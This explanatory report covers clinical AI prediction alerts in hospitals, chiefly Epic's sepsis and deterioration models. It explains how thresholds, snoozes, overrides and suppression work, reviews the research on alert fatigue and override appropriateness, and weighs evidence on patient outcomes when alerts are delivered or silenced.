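# Transparent AI predictions and alerts in clinical care, and when a human may justifiably silence them

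## What is an AI alert, and what are the ways to silence one?

Hospitals use software to estimate the chance that a patient is about to get worse or come to harm, such as from an infection turning into sepsis, a sudden decline on the ward, or a harmful reaction to a drug. This estimate is a prediction, a score or probability that a model computes whether or not anyone looks at it. An alert is the message the software sends to a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen. Predictions and alerts are both part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings, information or recommendations about a particular patient.

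Sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection, is the best-documented case. It affects 1.7 million adults in the United States each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's press summary *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, look like those of many other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals want early warning. But they also get a great many false warnings, and staff who see too many of them respond less and less, a lasting decline that clinicians call alert fatigue.

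Silencing an alert means stopping it, in any way, from having an effect. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it for one patient and carry on. A hospital suppresses alerts when it keeps them, or the predictions behind them, from the people who would act on them. It disables an alert when it switches off the whole type or model, for a unit or for everyone. The method matters because a doctor who overrides an alert has at least seen it.

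### One alert, step by step

Saint Louis University Hospital began using the Epic Sepsis Model in 2019. The model comes with Epic Systems' record software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems run. Aquino (2019) described the hospital's set-up in a magazine for pathologists, in enough detail to follow a single alert through it.

Every 15 minutes the software collected a patient's vital signs, blood results, other illnesses, drugs, and any tubes and lines, and fed them to the model, which produced a new score. The hospital had set the model to cover mainly the emergency department and the general wards. Patients outside the chosen units get no prediction, and no patient gets one while a hospital has the model disabled, as Michigan's did for a time in 2020. Missing data can have the same effect, even if nobody decided to silence the model. The current version of the model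 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the encounters with sepsis fell into the resulting gap.

A hospital can also compute the prediction and show it to no one, often for a good reason. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data but staff don't see its scores, so that researchers can compare them with what happened. Dutta and colleagues tested the model this way at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, before the group decided whether to use it. Wong and colleagues worked with four health systems that had moved to the new version and kept the old one running unseen. A hidden prediction doesn't help the patient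 that day, but it leaves a score that someone can check later.

A threshold then determines which scores set off an alert. Saint Louis set it at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards, so a patient scoring 7 set off an alert in the emergency department but not on a ward. The score only ranks patients; Dutta and colleagues warn that on the newer version a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Raising the threshold suppresses every alert for scores between the old threshold and the new one, without anyone at the bedside seeing it happen.

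The software then turns a score above the threshold into a message. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that stops the user's work until they deal with it. A passive alert, such as a coloured number in the patient list, appears on the screen without stopping work, and the user can ignore it. Further rules decide which roles receive the message and how soon it can repeat. The most common of these rules is the snooze, which holds back further alerts on a patient for a fixed time, often several hours, after one alert. Even an interruptive alert may not reach anyone. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Houston emergency departments where the pop-up appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

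A hard-stop alert blocks the user's action, for example by refusing a drug order until the prescriber changes the dose. A soft stop lets the user go on after a click or a stated reason. The Saint Louis pop-up was a soft stop. It directed the clinician to a set of sepsis orders if the symptoms fitted, and otherwise offered a choice of answers: the symptoms do not fit, the patient needs further assessment, or treatment is already under way. Consulting physicians could leave the matter to the treating doctor. A crude count would record both "does not fit" and "already under way" as overrides, although a clinician who chooses the first is judging the alert wrong and one who chooses the second is judging it right but late. Staff can also silence alerts by neglecting them. T. Scott Isbell, the hospital's director of clinical chemistry, estimated that staff responded to 50 to 60% of the alerts within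 half an hour.

The last step is to record predictions, alerts and responses in an audit log, a time-stamped list that the person who silences an alert cannot edit. A hospital can use the log to calculate its override rate, the share of alerts that users dismiss. This rate tends to be high, but it does not show whether the dismissals were right. Overrides are easy to log because users click to dismiss an alert. Suppressed alerts never reach a user, so a hospital can count them only if the log also includes the scores that did not produce a message.

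### What the numbers mean: Michigan, 2018–2019

Whether silencing is reasonable depends heavily on how often the alerts are right. The best-known test is a study by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in 2021 with data from ten months of 2018 and 2019. It evaluated the first version of the Epic model, which has since had a successor, so its results should not be used to judge the current product. It is still one of the best examples of how to calculate how often alerts are right.

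According to the NHLBI summary, 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, or about 6,920, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

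Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83% (about 29,820 of 35,903). Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of about 6,920), so a clinician has to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case of sepsis (1 divided by 0.12). Some accounts from 2021, including Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, give this number as 15, which the journal corrected in a notice, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

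Dividing 38,455 by 2,552 gives about 15, so a doctor who picked patients at random would find about one case for every 15 patients. The alert roughly halved the number of patients a doctor had to check to find each case.

How can specificity be 83% and nearly nine alerts in ten be false? Because sepsis was rare, at 6.6% of hospitalizations. With prevalence *p*, the relation is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

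For Michigan, the positive predictive value is (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or about 12%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 4% at a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis and about 33% at one where 20% do. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a vendor's figure for positive predictive value will hold for its own patients.

The eight-to-one figure also assumes that clinicians look at each patient only once, at the first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that if they went back every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would examine 109 patients for each case. Many of the true alerts also gave clinicians no new information. Only 183 of the septic patients whom the model identified had not received timely antibiotics. That is about one in 38 of the patients with an alert, which seems the fairest measure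 of what the alerts could have added. Of the 1,709 septic patients whom the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, so a missed alert did not necessarily mean that the patient went without timely treatment.

(Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence on one patient in 38 should end "and it is probably the fairest measure of what the alerts could have added.")

Epic and Singh's Michigan team also disagreed about how well the model ranked patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, while Singh's team found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different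 definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

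### Moving the threshold

Epic also replied that Michigan had set the threshold too low. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that a higher value would suit attending physicians and nurses. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) places Michigan's threshold of 6 within Epic's recommended range. Company figures reported by Aquino support Epic's point about false alerts, with positive predictive value rising from 16% at a threshold of 4 to 50% at a threshold of 40. But a higher threshold can only add to the missed cases, and the model was already missing two in three at Michigan.

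Raising the model's alert threshold reduces false alerts but misses more sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, 5,832 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of the cases with a positive predictive value of 11.4%, which means about 1,000 missed cases and 37,000 false alerts. At a higher threshold, it caught 60% with a positive predictive value of 20%, which means about 2,300 missed cases and 14,000 false alerts. The higher threshold therefore avoids about 18 false alerts for each additional case it misses.

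Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how long it takes to check a patient and how many of the missed cases a doctor would notice unaided. No threshold avoided the problem, since positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

### What later evaluations found

Later tests of the first version were mostly unfavorable. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that, on data from before patients were treated or tested, the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss. Its predictions may have partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, picked up from their orders. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital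 factors*.

An alert can look much more accurate when it is judged over a longer time window. In Ostermayer and colleagues' Houston study, 31% of the sepsis alerts were true over the whole hospital stay, but only 7.6% were true within six hours of the alert. In half of the septic patients with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. The table compares the main evaluations, with each hospital stay counted once.

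| Setting | Version | AUROC | Cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Houston, two emergency departments, 2023 | 1 | not reported | 41% | 31% |
| Four US health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

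The second version is better at ranking patients. Wong and colleagues scored both versions at all four of their sites, and the new one did better at every threshold. It still ranked patients well when they counted only the time before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Most of its alerts are still false. At Michigan, one of the four sites, the new version caught 60% of cases, and its positive predictive value was 13%, almost the same as in 2018–2019. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but the new version seems to have improved mostly by finding more cases.

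Sites still differ widely. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the old version and 95 used the new one.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals snooze repeat alerts. In their simulation, an eight-hour snooze cut the number of alerts substantially but made the remaining ones no more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts, evaluated a sepsis model hour by hour, as a clinician encounters it, instead of once per stay. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Adding an eight-hour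 snooze lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53.

Their explanation is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the snooze then hides a later, timely alert. The result comes from one hospital group that had not tuned the model to its own patients. It may also overstate the harm, since a nurse who checked a patient after the first alert might well watch that patient more closely. Still, a hospital that tests its model without the snooze and then turns the snooze on does not know how many cases its staff will miss.

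## How does alert fatigue arise, and does it harm patients?

Researchers disagree about why alert fatigue sets in, and each explanation points to a different remedy. Most of the evidence comes from drug alerts, which prescribing software raises by fixed rules, for example when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with another or is listed as an allergy in the patient's record. It is less clear whether clinicians tire of AI predictions in the same way.

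### Why clinicians stop responding

The simplest explanation for alert fatigue is desensitization, in which people stop noticing a message they see repeatedly. If this is right, clinicians respond best to an alert when it is new and less well over time, even if it is accurate. A hospital could regain some of their attention by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

Another explanation is that clinicians are overloaded. They have limited time and attention, so when many alerts and tasks arrive together, they can't sort the useful alerts from the rest. If this is right, we would expect clinicians to respond to alerts less often as alerts and work increase, even when the alerts are new. The remedy would be to send fewer alerts or lighten the work.

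It is also possible that nothing is wrong with the clinicians' attention. They may have learned that an alert is usually wrong and be giving it the weight it deserves. Suppose that an alert is right with probability *p*, that checking a patient costs *C*, and that catching a true case early is worth *B*. Checking is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *B* / *C* > 1 / *p*

With the Michigan figures for the first Epic model, checking alerts was worthwhile only if one early catch was worth more than about eight checks, or more than about 38 if we count only septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. For a disease as dangerous as sepsis, that may well be true. But for a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years, *p* is close to zero and the clinician is right to dismiss it. The remedy in that case is a more accurate alert, because urging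 clinicians to be more attentive would only waste their time.

### Evidence for each explanation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether desensitization or overload better explains alert fatigue. It used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

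Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood that a clinician would accept any one of them by 30% in relative terms. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would therefore be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. But clinicians who had more patients or more visits in a year accepted about as many alerts as their colleagues did, so workload itself did not seem to matter.

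Acceptance of six reminders that the network introduced during the study did not decline after their launch, which is evidence against desensitization. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a similar result for alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between. But there were only about 2,400 alerts in the five years, so the result is weak evidence about alerts that a doctor sees every day. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitization probably happens with some alerts, but it doesn't seem inevitable.

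The finding about repeats is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as part of overload because a clinician has to deal with each one, but they chose repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. A doctor who decided against a reminder in March has a good reason to dismiss it again in June, so the finding fits reasonable discounting at least as well as overload. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits overload poorly.

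The painkiller study shows more clearly that clinicians discriminate between alerts. They overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) for patients who had already had a painkiller of this kind. By subtraction, they overrode only 37 of the other 949 alerts (4%). Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not show such a large difference. Some of the overrides may still have been wrong, since a patient who has had no trouble with a drug so far may still be at risk from it.

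Interviews can show whether a doctor read an alert before dismissing it, which records cannot. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some didn't notice alerts at all, and one called them "part of the furniture". Others recognized an alert by its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which they mostly regarded as efficient and not as fatigue. Still others tried to work out what each alert meant and found the effort exhausting. Some of them eventually began dismissing alerts quickly to spare themselves.

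These doctors complained about irrelevant or repetitive alerts, which one of them compared to the "boy who cried wolf", and about alerts that came several at a time. The number of alerts seldom bothered them by itself. This agrees fairly well with the New York data. The two studies seem to conflict on workload, but their findings could both be true. The doctors said that fatigue got worse on busy ward rounds, late at night and on after-hours shifts, while Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians by their yearly totals, which can't show whether someone's responses get worse during a bad hour.

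The junior doctors also learned from their colleagues. One described watching others click through alerts while complaining about them. This suggests that a new doctor can pick up the habit of dismissing alerts before having time to tire of them, which none of the three explanations covers.

As far as Newton and colleagues know, all of these doctors used rule-based alerts. The researchers suggest that accurate AI alerts could cause the opposite problem, with busy doctors accepting them automatically. This seems a more distant worry for sepsis, because most sepsis alerts are still false.

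### Why an override rate measures neither fatigue nor error

Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier review that found clinicians override 49–96% of drug alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found almost the same range, 46–96%.

Override rates vary widely, partly because hospitals count different alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). Prescribers at a teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). Prescribers at the University of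 Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

A few bad alerts can also produce a large share of a hospital's overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an institution with 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time.

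The design of an alert also affects how often it is overridden. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one specialty hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The three types differed in how serious the problem was as well as in how hard the alert was to dismiss, so design can't explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital could lower its override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss, even if clinicians paid no more attention to them.

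To find out whether overrides are errors, someone has to review them. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatient drug alerts from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Poly and colleagues give the results by type of alert:

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
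|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate of another drug | 29% | 82% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction with another drug | 60% | 12% |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode the allergy and kidney function alerts almost equally often, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. That is about 6 inappropriate overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 69 per 100 kidney alerts. The two alerts would have looked equally bad from their override rates alone.

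The rates in the table are not good evidence of fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that fatigued clinicians would override every type of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians override some types much more than others, and are often wrong to override one in particular, they may be underestimating the danger it warns about. A hospital in this position might do better to explain the danger of a drug interaction more clearly than to send fewer interaction alerts.

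The overrides in Birmingham look more like fatigue. Clinicians there overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. They were probably right to dismiss most of them, since the patient had already received the drug in 70% of cases and the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 10%. But clinicians still overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of giving the patient the drug before. The doctors in the painkiller study, by contrast, had distinguished sharply between patients who had received the drug before and those who had not.

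Masud and colleagues accept that many of the overrides may reflect "automatism", a habit of dismissing alerts without a conscious decision. Physicians at the hospital told them informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason from the list. It is hard to believe that doctors who overrode nearly 99% of alerts in every group were weighing each one. Still, the override rate doesn't prove automatism, because a patient may have taken the drug safely elsewhere, or the clinician may have had another good reason.

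### Were the overrides right, and did harm follow?

The share of alert overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies widely between studies. Nanji and colleagues studied inpatients at a 793-bed hospital, where physicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2% of those concerning kidney function were. In the intensive care studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-related overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017.

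The share of overrides judged appropriate varies just as much for interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years as Nanji's outpatient study. It reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of interaction overrides in Nanji's study. In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed overrides of very severe interaction alerts and saw a need to make a recommendation in only 3.2% of them.

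Clinicians' judgment is unlikely to differ this much from one place to the next, so the verdicts must also depend on which alerts the software shows and what the reviewers count as a good reason. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but reviewers could consistently apply the wrong criteria. One of the most common reasons clinicians gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient, so whether such an override was safe could depend on what they did afterwards.

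Reviewers can also disagree about an alert because they are asking different questions. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists judged the content of 83% of 647 alerts to be correct. The errors included severe warnings about excess potassium when a patient on certain blood pressure drugs was also taking a laxative that contains very little potassium. An alert with correct content can still be useless, for instance if the doctor has already dealt with the danger.

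Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. The most useful figures come from a study of intensive care by Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018; not the Wong who wrote the sepsis study). They found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference.

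Suppose that 80 of every 100 overrides are appropriate, which is close to what the reviewers found for allergies and interactions in that study. About 2.2 adverse events would then follow the 80 appropriate overrides and about 3.3 would follow the 20 inappropriate ones, so the inappropriate fifth would account for 60% of the adverse events. Even so, more than 80% of the inappropriate overrides would be followed by no adverse event. Clinicians would therefore seldom see a bad result from dismissing an alert, and they could easily conclude that dismissing alerts was safe.

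The sixfold difference probably overstates how much harm the overrides caused. Patients whose doctors override alerts inappropriately may be sicker or be taking more dangerous drugs, and some would have been harmed even if the doctor had accepted the alert. Reviewers who can see from the chart that a patient was harmed may also be quicker to call the override a mistake. Other studies show only that overrides put patients at risk, not how many patients were harmed. Among the 158 inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 risked serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin, which some combinations of drugs can cause) and 26 risked heart damage.

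None of these studies separated fatigue from other reasons a doctor might wrongly override an alert, such as ignorance, haste or a misleading message, so they don't show that fatigue caused the harm. Some of the Australian junior doctors had seen patients miss doses or get prescriptions for drugs they were allergic to, and thought alert fatigue could lead to such errors. They also described harm from the interruption itself, and one said an alert could make a doctor who was keeping six things in mind forget two of them. These are recollections from 20 people, so they make harm from fatigue plausible but can't show how common it is.

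The evidence from bedside monitors is more dramatic and includes deaths linked to silenced alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found studies in which frequent false alerts made staff less responsive, and others in which hospitals turned alarms off or avoided them because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them. But Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warn against treating research on monitor alarms as direct evidence about alerts in record software. A monitor reacts to a measurement or a loose sensor, often with a sound that requires an immediate response, and different people usually control its settings.

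### Measuring fatigue itself

A hospital cannot tell whether alert fatigue is harming its patients unless it can detect the fatigue, and researchers have hardly begun to say how to do that. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present, and that rule used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

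Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. They say nobody has validated this measure yet.

A hypothetical ward gets 100 alerts a month, of which 20 call for action and 80 are false. Staff respond appropriately when they act on one of the 20 or dismiss one of the 80.

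| Month | True alerts acted on (of 20) | False alerts dismissed (of 80) | Override rate | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60 | 64% | 76% |
| 2 | 17 | 61 | 64% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 59 | 64% | 74% |
| 4 | 10 | 66 | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 16 | 60 | 64% | 76% |
| 6 | 11 | 74 | 83% | 85% |
| 7 | 10 | 75 | 85% | 85% |
| 8 | 9 | 76 | 87% | 85% |

By month 8, staff are missing more than half of the true alerts, yet their rate of appropriate responses has risen from about 76% to 85%. This happens because false alerts outnumber true ones by four to one, so staff who dismissed every alert without looking would score 80%. The overall rate can therefore mislead a hospital that doesn't count the true alerts separately.

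If it does, the measure works much better. Staff acted on 48 of 60 true alerts (80%) in the first three months and on 30 of 60 (50%) in the last three. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives *z* = 3.4, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The fall has to be sustained because a drop in a single month may be temporary. The response rate in month 4 was also 50%, significantly below the baseline (*z* = 2.6), but it returned to 80% a month later, as it might after a brief staff shortage. The test assumes that responses are independent, but on a real ward a few doctors answer most of the alerts, so the hospital would need more data to be equally confident.

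The hospital still has to rule out other causes before it can attribute the worse responses to alerts. The ward may have lost nurses in month 6, or new junior doctors may have arrived. The hospital could compare the ward with a similar one that gets fewer alerts, or check whether staff had also become slower at tasks that involve no alerts.

A more serious problem is that the measure works only if clinicians accept enough alerts at first for a decline to show. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts throughout the study, and the Birmingham clinicians accepted 1.1% of theirs. Those rates can hardly fall further, so a hospital that started measuring now could find no fatigue where it seems most likely. It would have to record responses from the day it introduces an alert, and even then some staff may already have learned to dismiss alerts elsewhere.

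## What do patients lose when a useful alert is silenced?

Patients lose something from a silenced alert only if it would have led someone to give them better or earlier care. Even an accurate prediction may not do this, because staff may already know that the patient is getting worse, have no effective treatment to offer, or respond in a way that does harm. Researchers estimate the loss by comparing patients whose alerts reached someone with similar patients whose alerts did not.

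Their results range from fewer deaths to more. Good evidence is also scarce. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary, notes that few medical AI models have reached randomized trials and that even fewer of those have clearly helped patients.

### Deterioration alerts at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates how likely a ward patient is to need intensive care or die. Thomas Nahass and colleagues reported in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026 what happened when 11 of the group's hospitals began acting on the score. Before the change, the software computed the score but staff did not use it. Afterwards, a high score triggered a message to the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on the wards. The study therefore comes close to comparing silenced alerts with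 delivered ones.

According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, such as vital signs, blood results and nurses' assessments. It messages the rapid response team's phones only when the score is above 60. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the alerts were linked to the team to 18.6% afterwards. The share of these patients whom the team evaluated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a surge in transfers to intensive care.

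After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. The odds of death, meaning deaths divided by survivors, were therefore 18% lower, which one heading in Pennic's article misreports as 18% fewer deaths. If mortality starts at 23.1%, an odds ratio of 0.82 lowers it to 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. The other 1.2 points of the unadjusted fall seem to come from differences in the patients.

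Even the adjusted effect is surprisingly large. The team evaluated about 12 more patients in every 100 than before. If those extra visits alone had prevented 3.3 deaths, they would have saved more than a quarter of the additional patients. The team may also have reached other patients earlier, but it is hard to believe that the messages alone produced the whole effect. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team. A hospital that silenced the messages but kept the training might lose only part of the benefit.

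Mortality in the study may also have fallen for unrelated reasons. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that other events at the same time can strongly distort before-and-after studies of warning scores. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas began validating the score in February 2023, while it was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record software, a process it expected to finish in October 2024. Such a move can change many aspects of care besides the alerts.

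A study can deal with this problem by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except that only the first sets off alerts, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the same Epic model on four wards of an academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. It found fewer escalations of care among patients just above the threshold. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, and those with the highest scores may benefit more or less.

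Its measure of success is also ambiguous. Escalations included cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care, but also calls to the rapid response team. In New Jersey, the alerts were meant to increase visits from that team. Deaths are easier to interpret, although a study needs many more patients to detect a change in them.

Researchers at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York studied 2,740 adults on four units, sending alerts about some patients and generating but withholding alerts about others. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports fewer deaths among patients whose alerts were sent. The study is a direct test of suppressing alerts, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

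### The alerts that RWJBarnabas suppressed

RWJBarnabas got these results while deliberately suppressing some alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group adjusted the system because it was too sensitive, and chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. According to Pennic, the software also sends no message if the patient is receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a recent rapid response or sepsis alert within six hours.

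The first two exceptions are easy to defend. Intensive care provides a compensating safeguard, meaning another check that protects against the danger while an alert is silenced. Comfort care aims to relieve symptoms, so an urgent visit from a critical care team may not help much.

The six-hour rule seems riskier because a sepsis alert shows only that the software sent a message, whereas after a rapid response call the team has probably seen the patient. If a busy nurse dismisses the sepsis alert, the patient's deterioration score could pass 60 without the team being alerted for hours. A safer rule would start the six hours when someone examines the patient.

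Mortality fell with these rules in place, so the rules did not cancel out the benefit. But a study would have to compare hospitals with and without them to show whether the rules caused any deaths.

### Randomized trials of warnings about deterioration

The strongest evidence that a warning can save lives comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), a risk score that the care team can see in a patient's record but that doesn't interrupt anyone. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, since nurses tend to check more often when something worries them. It updates the score every hour.

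Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or to continue as usual. Randomizing whole units helps because a doctor who sees one patient's score might also treat the next patient differently. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

These raw rates imply a 42% reduction. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives 35.6%, along with hospital stays that were 11.2% shorter and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The lower figure for deaths was probably adjusted for differences between the units' patients, which can easily remain when only 74 units are randomly assigned.

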